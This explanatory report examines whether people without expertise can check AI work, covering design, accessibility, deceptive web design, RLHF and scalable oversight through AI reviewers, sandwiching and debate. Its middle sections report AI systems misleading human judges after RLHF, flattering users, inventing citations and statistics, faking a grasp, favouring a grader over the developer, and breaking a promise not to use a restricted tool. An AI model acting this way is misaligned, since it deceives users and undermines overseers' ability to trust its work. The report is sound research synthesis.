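Without help, participants flagged 50.9% of the unsafe translations and 26.7% of the safe ones, which is better than chance (a d′ of about 0.6). They may have recognised Spanish words that resemble English ones, or noticed that a translation seemed too short.

This ability would not protect a neighbour very well. If 20 of 100 translations were unsafe, participants performing at these rates would send about 68, including 10 unsafe ones. About 86% of the translations they sent would be safe, compared with 80% of all the translations. Their confidence would not help identify the unsafe ones, because participants judging unsafe translations were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Most of the aids that Ki and colleagues tested, such as translating the Spanish back into English, improved people's decisions.

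Museum visitors who saw misleading errors were slightly less willing to use the translator again than those who saw errors that changed the meaning without affecting the choice of picture. The visitors found out after each choice whether they had picked the right picture, but someone who sends a neighbour a mistranslated health notice may never learn that anything was wrong with it.

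## Can people without design training judge AI design?

Anyone can say whether they like the look of a salon's booking page, and no designer can prove them wrong. But customers must also be able to book on it, including those who cannot see the screen, and it should not trick them into buying or signing up for something. The fact that the salon's owner likes the page is poor evidence that it meets these requirements.

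### Do trained and untrained people like the same designs?

Few researchers have asked professionals and non-professionals to judge the same AI-made designs. *User acceptance of AI-generated cinematic concept art*, a study in East Asia, compared how the two groups rated AI images of the kind film-makers use to plan scenes. The groups did not differ significantly in how much an image's beauty or storytelling potential affected their acceptance of it. The study included no comparable human-made images, so it cannot show whether either group judges AI work differently from human work.

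In *Clinical and Patient Comparison of AI and Expert Digital Smile Design*, patients and dental experts rated plans for how a patient's teeth should look. Patients gave an average score of 97.6 out of 100, and experts gave 96.6. Both averages were so close to the maximum that the two groups had little room to disagree.

In *Usable but Conventional*, Romero, Wiese and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people to rate interface prototypes without telling them whether a person or an AI had made each one. The AI's prototypes got good ratings for usability and efficiency, but neutral or poor ones for originality. The ratings came from a questionnaire, so they show how usable the prototypes seemed, and people may still struggle to complete a task with an interface that seems easy.

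Most other recent studies asked only professional designers, who often disagree with one another. In *DesignPref* (2025), 20 designers chose between pairs of AI-made interfaces, and their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten designers ranked AI-made posters, logos and other graphics. They agreed more than chance, but only about as much as people agree about sushi or films. They agreed more about lettering and whether the layout matched the brief than about whether the colours went well together. They also differed in strictness, with the most lenient designer flagging 3% of images as containing something unrelated to the brief and the strictest flagging 26%.

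The technology site 9to5Mac reports a similar result from an Apple study, *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (2025). When researchers judged pairs of interfaces that designers had already ranked, they agreed with the designers 49.2% of the time, about the rate expected from chance.

If a designer dislikes a page that its owner likes, another designer might well agree with the owner. Customers' tastes may differ from both the owner's and the designers'. *UI-Bench* (2025), which had experts compare AI-built websites, cites 2003 research that found only moderate agreement between expert and lay tastes.

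### Finding problems by looking

Researchers can measure more exactly how well people spot flaws that make a design hard to use. In *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation*, Nielsen (1992) gave three groups the transcript of a telephone banking call. The first group was 31 computing students with no training in interface design, whom Nielsen called "novices". The second was 19 usability specialists, and the third was 14 usability specialists who also knew telephone systems.

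In the transcript, a caller wants to move $1,000 between two accounts. The caller keys in the account details and the amount in cents, hears everything read back, and presses 1 to confirm. The system only then announces, "You do not have access to use this function." The caller had never authorised the bank to accept transfers by telephone.

The transcript contained 16 known problems. The table shows the average share of them that each group found and how many people in each group noticed four particular problems.

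| | Students | Usability specialists | Usability specialists who knew telephone systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 problems | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| The 8 major problems | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| The error message comes too late | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Callers must give the amount in cents | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Callers must press # even when the system doesn't need it | 3% | 32% | 71% |
| The error message doesn't say how to solve the problem | 6% | 11% | 21% |

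Most of the students noticed the worst problems, and Nielsen thought that fixing three of these would improve the system tremendously. But only one of the 31 students noticed that callers were likely to forget the # key. General usability training helped people notice this problem, and experience with telephone systems helped much more. As with security faults, people were better at finding the kinds of problems they already knew about.

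Asking more untrained people helps less than it would if each person found problems independently. Groups of five students found 51% of the problems on average, but would have found about 71% (1 − 0.78⁵) if each student had an independent 22% chance of finding each problem. They fell short because they tended to notice the same obvious problems and miss the same subtle ones. It took 14 students to find more than 75%, while groups of three to five usability specialists found 74–87%.

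These are hit rates only, because Nielsen did not report false alarms. He compiled the list of problems from his own review and the participants' comments, so it leaves out any that everyone missed. The system was made by people, and comparable evidence about AI-made interfaces is scarce. If AI tools now avoid the most obvious mistakes, the remaining problems may mostly be the kind that Nielsen's students overlooked.

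AI tools also explain their designs, which can make a page seem more carefully checked than it is. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 interfaces made by five tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, with the tools' own explanations of them. On average, the interfaces delivered about 75% of what the explanations described, counting partly finished features as half. The figure was 66% for tasks that depended on how the interface behaved. Those tasks also implied 16 needs that the prompts did not state, such as preventing errors or letting users recover from them. Four of the five tools met at most one.

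Imteyaz and colleagues argue that people without design expertise are least likely to notice such failures, but they did not test this. Some claims in an explanation are easy to check. For example, the owner can test whether a menu works from the keyboard by trying it without the mouse, but an owner who takes the explanation as proof won't do so.

### What users can find out

Untrained people can provide evidence of how they themselves use a design, which a designer cannot. Aristotle argued that the person who lives in a house judges it better than its builder does, and his point applies here. A designer may predict that customers will overlook a button, but only customers can show whether they do.

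Using a system also draws attention to what is missing from it. In Nielsen's combined results from six systems, a single reviewer of a working system found 30% of the problems caused by a missing element, compared with 26% of all problems. A single reviewer of a system on paper found 33% and 45%, respectively. He suggests that people using a working system notice a missing element because they get stuck without it, while people reading a paper version turn to the next page.

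The salon owner's trial is useful for this reason, but the owner is an unusual user of the page. They asked for it, know what it should do, and know that a "half head" is a type of highlighting. A new customer may not know which service to choose. Repeating the trial five times would not help, because the owner would bring the same knowledge each time.

In a usability test, several people from the intended audience try the same tasks without help while someone watches where they hesitate or fail. Suppose one customer in five cannot find the button that confirms a booking. A single tester chosen at random has an 80% chance of finding it, which would leave the problem undetected. The chance that every tester finds it falls to about 33% with five testers (0.8⁵) and about 11% with ten.

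A small test can still miss problems that affect few people. If a fault stops one customer in 50, there is about a 90% chance that none of five randomly chosen testers will run into it. Tests can also miss small delays. Nielsen gives the example of information that appears in different places on different screens, which may slow each user by less than a second. Hardly anyone would notice this in a test, but the delays add up for someone who uses the system all day. A trained reviewer can spot the inconsistency by comparing the screens.

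### Can disabled people use it?

Ordinary testers may also have no trouble with a page that a blind person cannot use. In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build 90 websites from plain-language requests: 30 each of course catalogues, meal planners and travel journals. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. Automated checkers then tested the sites against the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the standard reference for making websites usable by disabled people.

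Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every test of whether their features worked, but all 90 had accessibility faults. On average, each site had faults in 80 elements, such as buttons or pieces of text.

All 90 sites had text with too little contrast against its background. The guidelines require a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text, but a common light grey on white has a ratio of about 2.8 to 1. An owner with good eyesight can read the grey text easily and may think it looks elegant.

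Other accessibility faults are invisible on the screen. In 27 of the 30 meal planners, some form fields lacked reliable labels in the code. A screen reader, which reads pages aloud to blind people, might announce such a field without saying what to type in it. One course catalogue had a button that displayed "EpochHistory, in context" with the hidden label "Go to course catalog". People who control a computer by voice can have trouble with such a button, because they may say the words they see while the software listens for the hidden ones.

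Three blind testers tried one site of each kind, chosen from the sites with the best accessibility scores. Every tester had problems with every site. On the meal planner they reported ten, seven and five problems, so even people with the same disability can experience the same page differently. The checkers' fault counts were a poor guide to how much trouble the testers had. The travel journal had 25 faulty elements, the most of the three sites, but the testers reported only two or three problems each.

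Huq and colleagues did not ask untrained people to look for the faults, so we don't know how many they would notice. An owner who judged a site by ordinary use could even choose the less accessible version. When the researchers gave the agents general instructions for checking accessibility, the average accessibility score of 24 matched sites rose from 88 to 92 out of 100, but the average score for working features fell from 97 to 78. An owner who tried both versions might notice the broken features and miss the improved accessibility.

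### Does it manipulate people?

A page that is easy to use can also work against its users. Deceptive designs steer people towards choices they might not otherwise make, for example with invented reviews or false claims that stock is running out. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) studied whether people would notice such features in websites that an AI made for them.

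In the study, 20 people recruited online used the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-4o, to work for an imaginary shoe shop. Participants needed basic knowledge of web programming, and 17 rated themselves at least competent at web development. But 15 said they were novices or advanced beginners in deceptive design. Most were therefore closer to practitioners at building websites, while closer to untrained judges at recognising manipulation.

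Half of the participants asked ChatGPT for a page of products, and half for a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. They then asked it twice to increase either sales of the shop's own shoe or the number of sign-ups, depending on the page. The researchers excluded people who asked for particular design features or used words such as "force", so that ChatGPT would make the design decisions.

Six of the 20 first versions contained deceptive elements, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five each and a maximum of nine. These included invented reviews, limited-time offers and pre-ticked sign-up boxes. The definition was broad enough to also cover placing the shop's own shoe first on the page, which many people would consider ordinary salesmanship. Invented reviews are harder to defend, and the researchers say such reviews break European law.

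Seventeen participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their site. Participants explained their ratings by mentioning things like the site's appearance and whether it worked, which are proxies for quality here. The two dissatisfied participants complained about the design or about broken features.

The researchers then asked directly about the morality of the design. Four participants objected to fake reviews, false urgency or offers that were hard to decline. A fifth mentioned that the site invented reviews but considered it legitimate. At least five participants had noticed deceptive elements, and more may have, because the study did not ask participants to list them. Some may have cared less because the shop was imaginary.

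Participants who knew more about deceptive design were not obviously more likely to object. Three of the 15 who knew little about it objected, as did one of the five who knew more. Both are 20%, but the groups are far too small to rule out a difference.

ChatGPT had often explained what it was doing, and once said it was adding messages to create a "fear of missing out". It gave only one weak warning, about a pre-ticked box. The researchers also tried some of the participants' requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and nine of the ten resulting sites contained deceptive elements. Claude explicitly warned about one of them. These models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. In a larger study of AI-made parts for online shops, *Deception at Scale* (2025), reviewers found at least one deceptive design in 603 of 1,080 components, or 56%.

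Recognising some of these tricks takes no design training. If the booking page displays five glowing reviews that no customer wrote, the salon owner is better placed than any designer to know they are fake. But an owner who asked for more bookings may be pleased with whatever brings them in. A usability test might also miss the problem, because a customer who believes an invented review can book without difficulty.

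## What happens when AI is trained on the approval of people who cannot check it?

A salon owner who clicks "thumbs up" on a finished booking page may be helping to train the next AI model. Developers have long trained models on people's approval, so mistakes people miss can affect what later models learn.

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, an AI tries something, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. RLHF bases the reward on people's judgements. First, people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A second AI model, called the reward model, then learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

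P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Developers then train the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, so people don't have to judge each of the huge number of answers the AI tries out. But the reward model learns only from which answers people chose, so it also learns to reward mistakes that people tend to miss.

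Training AI on human approval involved untrained judges from early on. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the preferences of non-experts in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, and DeepMind said the method would let people with no technical experience teach AI. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements, which took one person less than an hour to make. Most people can recognise a good backflip, though few could define one precisely enough for a computer.

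Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers knew what the raters were missing, so they could fix this by adding lines to the picture that helped people judge depth.

### Being right and being convincing

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Raters approve all the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, because they miss the mistakes. That makes 82 approved answers. The table shows two ways in which training could raise that number to 91.

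| | Before training | The AI gets more answers right | The AI's wrong answers become more convincing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 85 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 30 | 15 | 30 |
| Share of wrong answers that raters approve | 40% | 40% | 70% |
| Wrong answers approved | 12 | 6 | 21 |
| All answers approved | 82 | 91 | 91 |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 85% | 93% | 77% |

When people can't check an answer, training rewards a model equally for learning to be right and for learning only to sound right, although the first makes approved answers more reliable and the second makes them less reliable. Training will tend towards whichever is easier to learn, and on hard questions that may be sounding right.

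The incentive to be right also weakens as the AI becomes more convincing. When raters miss 40% of mistakes, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval by 60 percentage points. When they miss 70%, correcting it raises that chance by only 30 points. If raters caught every mistake, making wrong answers more convincing would not increase approval.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) proves a related result about raters who see only part of what an AI does. If the behaviour that earns the most approval is not the best behaviour, it must involve "deceptive inflation", "overjustification" or both when compared with the best behaviour. Deceptive inflation means making the work look better than it is, for example by hiding error messages. Overjustification means doing worse work to make its good points more visible, as when an AI writes progress reports instead of testing the booking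 page.

### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes an AI better at convincing people without making it more accurate. They used two small models, Llama-2-7B for a reading task and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for a programming task.

The judges in both tasks had relevant experience. In the reading task, the AI chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had the text and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten computing and electronics students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

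Wen and colleagues trained the reading AI in two ways, each with a different reward model. One model had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two AI models. They rewarded the programming AI for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because judges in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

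RLHF barely changed how often the AI was correct, but it had these effects on the judges:

| | Reading, reward from ratings of arguments | Reading, reward from public votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of answers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

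The last row covers only questions that the AI got wrong both before and after training. In one of the reading conditions, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

The programming judges spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF and tried slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain their mistakes. One judge was certain that a wrong program was correct because it passed all four of the judge's tests, but it passed only 27% of the full set. The wrong programs had also become harder to read. In the reading task, the AI made up statistics to support a wrong answer, and a judge cited them as a reason for agreeing.

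Wen and colleagues also trained the AI with a reward for being correct. It then gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled judges far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious flaws in the reading experiment. During training, the program cut the texts so short that the AI lacked the information to answer about 86–88% of the questions, and could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly. The reward model never saw the texts, so it had no way to check whether the answers were right.

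Chandna and colleagues repeated the public-votes version with full texts, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the part with human judges.

The original reading results are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, but they illustrate what can happen when a grader cannot check the work. A reward model without access to the text is like a salon owner who cannot read code, since both have to go by how good the result seems. The programming results are less doubtful, because the cuts affected only about a third of the problems. But a strict length limit may have encouraged the dense code that judges found hard to read.

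### Evidence from later models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards used to train the model. Before the release, a small trial suggested that users liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI chose to follow the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The company believes that several changes together caused the problem, and that the clicks helped to weaken the influence of the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

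*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found high satisfaction alongside unreliability. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a large increase. In a marketplace test, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric.

Made-up sources are another fault that readers can easily miss. For *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to freely available models from before and after post-training, the stage that includes RLHF and similar methods. The rate of made-up citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Naboulsi also built a simple evaluator that scored only surface features of the citations, such as their number, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred answers from the post-trained models 86% of the time. The study doesn't prove that rewards caused the fake citations. Post-trained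 models are better at following instructions, so they may have made up more sources in response to people's requests for them.

### Specialists, tests and AI graders

Developers now combine ordinary people's approval with other rewards. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update lists rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, as well as for answers that users like.

AI developers can pay specialists to rate the answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, found that people without the relevant expertise had difficulty judging some comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends expert ratings and fact-checking when raters prefer fluent wrong answers.

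But specialists miss things too. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), expert raters checked facts more carefully than crowd workers did, but still imperfectly. The experienced developers in Jost and colleagues' experiment typically left three of five common security faults in their own programs. Specialist raters should therefore reduce the number of mistakes that earn a reward, but the rest will be ones that specialists overlook and that a customer has little chance of finding.

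The reward can also come from automatic checks, such as running a program on a set of tests or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. A confident tone doesn't affect these checks, but the AI is rewarded for any work that passes, even if it is bad in other ways. For example, a booking page that sends customers' telephone numbers to strangers could still pass every test of whether they can make and cancel bookings. The tests may also have loopholes. Naboulsi cites an audit that found 16% of 1,968 tasks with hand-written checks were exploitable. And no simple test can measure whether a condolence letter is tactful.

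AI graders can judge such qualities, and much more cheaply than people. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) notes that two public collections of training comparisons, UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, use AI judges, while HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use people. An AI grader can read code that the salon owner cannot, but it may have its own biases. In *Style Over Substance*, GPT-4 rated answers with several minor factual errors at 1206 and short correct answers at 1096 on a chess-style scale. With that gap, the answers with errors would win about 65% of comparisons between the two. Newer graders are probably better at checking facts than GPT-4, but developers still need a way to find out where their grader goes wrong. Researchers have also tried to help human raters with AI-written critiques and debates between AI systems.

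### Learning what the grader wants

An AI might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader wants and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

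If a grader and a developer want the same thing, a model's behaviour does not reveal which of them it is trying to satisfy. The researchers therefore made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded a certain coding style and that the developer, OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. They then measured the "grader gap":

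grader gap = how often the model uses the style when it believes the grader wants it − how often it does so when it believes the developer wants it

A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of about zero, and one that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points. The gap tended to grow over the training run. The researchers also tried the method on a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

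They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could not finish its task without the tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives these results:

| How often the model broke its promise | Earlier in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
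| Believed the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |

In a simpler case, a user asked a late version of the model for a random odd number. A stray note in the input indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4".

These versions of o3 were not the released product, and safety training might have changed the results. The graders in the invented documents were automated, so the experiment doesn't show how a model treats a human judge who knows little. But it does suggest a limit to what better graders can achieve. If a model behaves well because it expects a competent grader to check its work, it may behave differently for a salon owner who can't check it.

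### Length, bold type and public votes

Public rankings of AI models also depend on ordinary people's approval. On Chatbot Arena, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A formula like the one used for reward models turns the votes into a ranking. Developers use such votes to evaluate and advertise their models, and sometimes to train them.

*Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) estimated how the site would rank models if their answers were similar in length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length mattered most. In a later analysis, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, length had a weight of 0.24, while headings, lists and bold type each had 0.03 or less. LMArena (now Arena) also found that answers with a very positive tone beat neutral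 ones 64% of the time.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes on a similar French government site. An answer with noticeably more bold type (one standard deviation more) had 11% higher odds of winning, after they adjusted for which models wrote the answers and for other features of style. In an otherwise even contest, that raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 53%. More varied vocabulary raised it to about 54%. These effects are small for a single vote, but adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

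Voters may be right to reward these things, since a longer answer may be more complete and bold type can help people find what they need. Zilinskas and colleagues found that, among 38 models, fully adjusting the ranking for style lowered its correlation with one broad measure of ability from 0.72 to 0.64. If style only misled voters, the adjustment should have brought the ranking closer to independent tests of ability.

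Some votes, however, are plainly mistaken. Surge AI describes one in which the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. The voter could have discovered this without any expertise, but needed a reason to do the arithmetic. Surge AI sells ratings by paid specialists, so it has an interest in criticising free ones.

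### When approval is the right signal

Developers should use ordinary people's approval for some purposes, such as training a model to write stories that the public enjoys. General readers mildly preferred AI prose that trained writers disliked, so a model trained to please the writers might please the public less.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developers' judgement by applying it to more cases, provide evidence about facts, or have the authority to decide how the AI should behave. Patients might reasonably have authority over the tone of a medicine leaflet, but their approval is only weak evidence that the dose it gives is right.

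Even on questions of value, a rating may not express a settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two collections of ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. When they excluded highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. People can also like something at first and regret it later, so even a company that only wants to please its users may learn little from a click made seconds after an answer appears.

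Developers could ask people to rate accuracy separately from style, so that a pleasant style does not raise an answer's accuracy rating. The published version of *Style Over Substance* (2025) tested this. Separate ratings made AI judges considerably better at assessing factual accuracy but did not significantly help crowd workers.

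## Can tools, tests and other AI systems make up for the missing skill?

A person who cannot check AI work alone can still get help. The salon owner could ask the AI to follow good security practice, have a second AI review the code, or run a program that scans it for known faults. Such aids do part of the checking, but each leaves the owner with something to decide.

### Asking for security

The simplest aid is a more detailed request. In *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026), Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, built six small web applications, including a blog, a shop and a task manager. It built each one twice, once from a plain description and once from the same description plus a list of security requirements. The list was the same for all six applications and drew on a public catalogue of common web risks. One requirement was to check whether each user may see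 each record, which is the check missing from the salon's booking page.

Andročec then searched all twelve programs for faults with automatic scanners and by hand. The versions built from plain descriptions had 51 confirmed faults, 13 rated high or critical, while the versions built with the list had 24, none that serious. The list helped in all six pairs, but Claude Code built each version only once and its output varies from run to run, so the true effect could be much larger or smaller.

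The most severe fault was in the plain version of the task manager. When people log in, the program gives them a digital pass signed with a secret key, and the AI had written that key into the code. Anyone who learned the key could forge a pass to any account. No scanner exposed this attack, and Andročec confirmed it only through manual testing. The scanners' most serious warning was a false alarm. Scanners that read the code detected 38 of the 75 confirmed faults, and scanners that probe the running program detected 33, so an owner who ran only one kind would have missed about half.

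The salon owner could paste such a list into a request without understanding it, but could not tell from using the page whether the AI had followed it. Vaguer requests are less dependable. When Deng and colleagues asked an agent for "production-ready" code, it reintroduced fewer of the faults that came from unstated security rules (6.1% instead of 24.2%), but more of those that came from an insecure instruction (25.0% instead of 8.3%). An example of an insecure instruction is a request for a page where staff can see the day's bookings without logging in. There were only 70 faults, divided among several causes, so the increase could be due to chance.

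Asking the AI to keep improving its code may not help either. Andročec cites an experiment in which five rounds of AI refinement increased critical vulnerabilities by 37.6%.

### A second AI as reviewer

People who have an AI write their code will probably have an AI review it too. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) imitated an office worker who does this. They had ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each write three scripts, which collected prices from web pages, sent batches of emails and sorted files. They then asked Claude Code to review each script and list up to five common security vulnerabilities.

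Claude Code listed exactly five findings for every script, 45 in all. It may have found more and stopped at the limit, or it may have padded some lists. Kahn and Hastings did not confirm the findings by hand or include a script known to be sound, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. The findings also varied in importance. One was a flaw that could let an attacker reach a company's internal network, and another was code that never ran. An office worker would have to rely on the AI's own account of which findings mattered.

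False alarms are a problem with AI reviewers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judged correct code to have failed its requirements, and that more detailed instructions could make this worse. The wrong verdicts sometimes came with persuasive explanations. A user who asks for a repair each time the reviewer reports a fault may therefore replace working code.

A reviewer can also miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. Suppose a program has 100 faults and each of two reviewers finds 60 of them. Together they will find about 84 if they miss faults independently, but only 60 if they miss the same ones.

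Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested AI reviewers on 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that had written the work, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another company's model, GPT-5.4, raised this to 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper model from another company was no better a reviewer than the original model. Song also had to discard some sessions because of failed calls or doubtful records.

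Even the mixed pair missed more than four in ten errors. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it seems. Song cites a 2025 analysis by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors. If two AI reviewers approve the booking page, the owner has some extra reason to trust it, but much less than two independent inspections would give.

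### Testing whether help works

"Scalable oversight" refers to methods meant to let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided. Testing such a method requires tasks that are too hard for the people using it but whose right answers somebody knows. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a suitable design called "sandwiching", because the AI's ability lies between the participants' and the experts'. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the AI without consulting an expert, and experts then judge how well they did.

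Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version that checked people's answers against a published answer key. Participants answered difficult exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to read. They could question an AI assistant as much as they liked. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did by themselves.

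The results come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues recruited five for each, but left out one from each group who did much better than the rest without help and also outperformed the AI.

The gain also doesn't show that people could tell when the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI gets 60 of 100 questions right. A person knows the answers to 30 of the 100 for certain, including 12 that the AI gets wrong. If the person answers those 30 and copies the AI's answers to the other 70, they will score 72, beating the AI without judging its answer to any question they couldn't already answer.

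In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the original data and found signs of this strategy. On the exam questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the AI were less likely to answer correctly. But they may have talked longer because those questions were harder. If the strategy does explain part of the gain, that part will shrink as AI systems learn the facts that people used to supply.

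Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. In the first experiment, 192 people discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's original answers. Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers. The arguments did not improve accuracy overall, although they seemed to help when the AI was wrong.

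In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each researched 48 answers by GPT-4, spending about 20 minutes online per question. The half who also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate scored 73%, and the others scored 74%. Again, neither group did better than if they had accepted every answer. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful, so better suggestions might have helped.

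Ten other people answered the same questions using web searches but no AI, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while two scored below 60%. The group is too small to show that people do better without AI, but the range of scores suggests that some untrained people are much better at research than others.

### Critique and debate

In critique, one AI lists the faults in a piece of work, and a person only has to decide whether they are real. This can make a hidden fault much easier to check. If the critic reports that strangers can read the salon's customer records, it could show the owner how to open one without logging in, so the owner would see the problem without reading any code. The owner gets no similar demonstration that the page is safe when the critic finds nothing.

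*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier research, larger models were better critics but also produced work that was harder to criticise. It also cites tests in which four forms of oversight all succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, and that answer is correct half the time.

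Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, with GPT-4o arguing. Half the participants held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 and less familiar topics in science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. About half of their 507 participants started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This is why accuracy before the debates was so low.

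| Share of correct judgements | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped judges in both experiments, but a single adviser did not. Guessing would have been right half the time, so many judges were still poor at telling which side was right, even after a debate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups reached 65.3% accuracy when each member's vote was weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

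Earlier research also gave mixed results. Carro and colleagues report that debate has worked better when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. When they had no such text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Developers also can't count on a weaker AI to replace the human judge. In one set of tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could have been due to chance.

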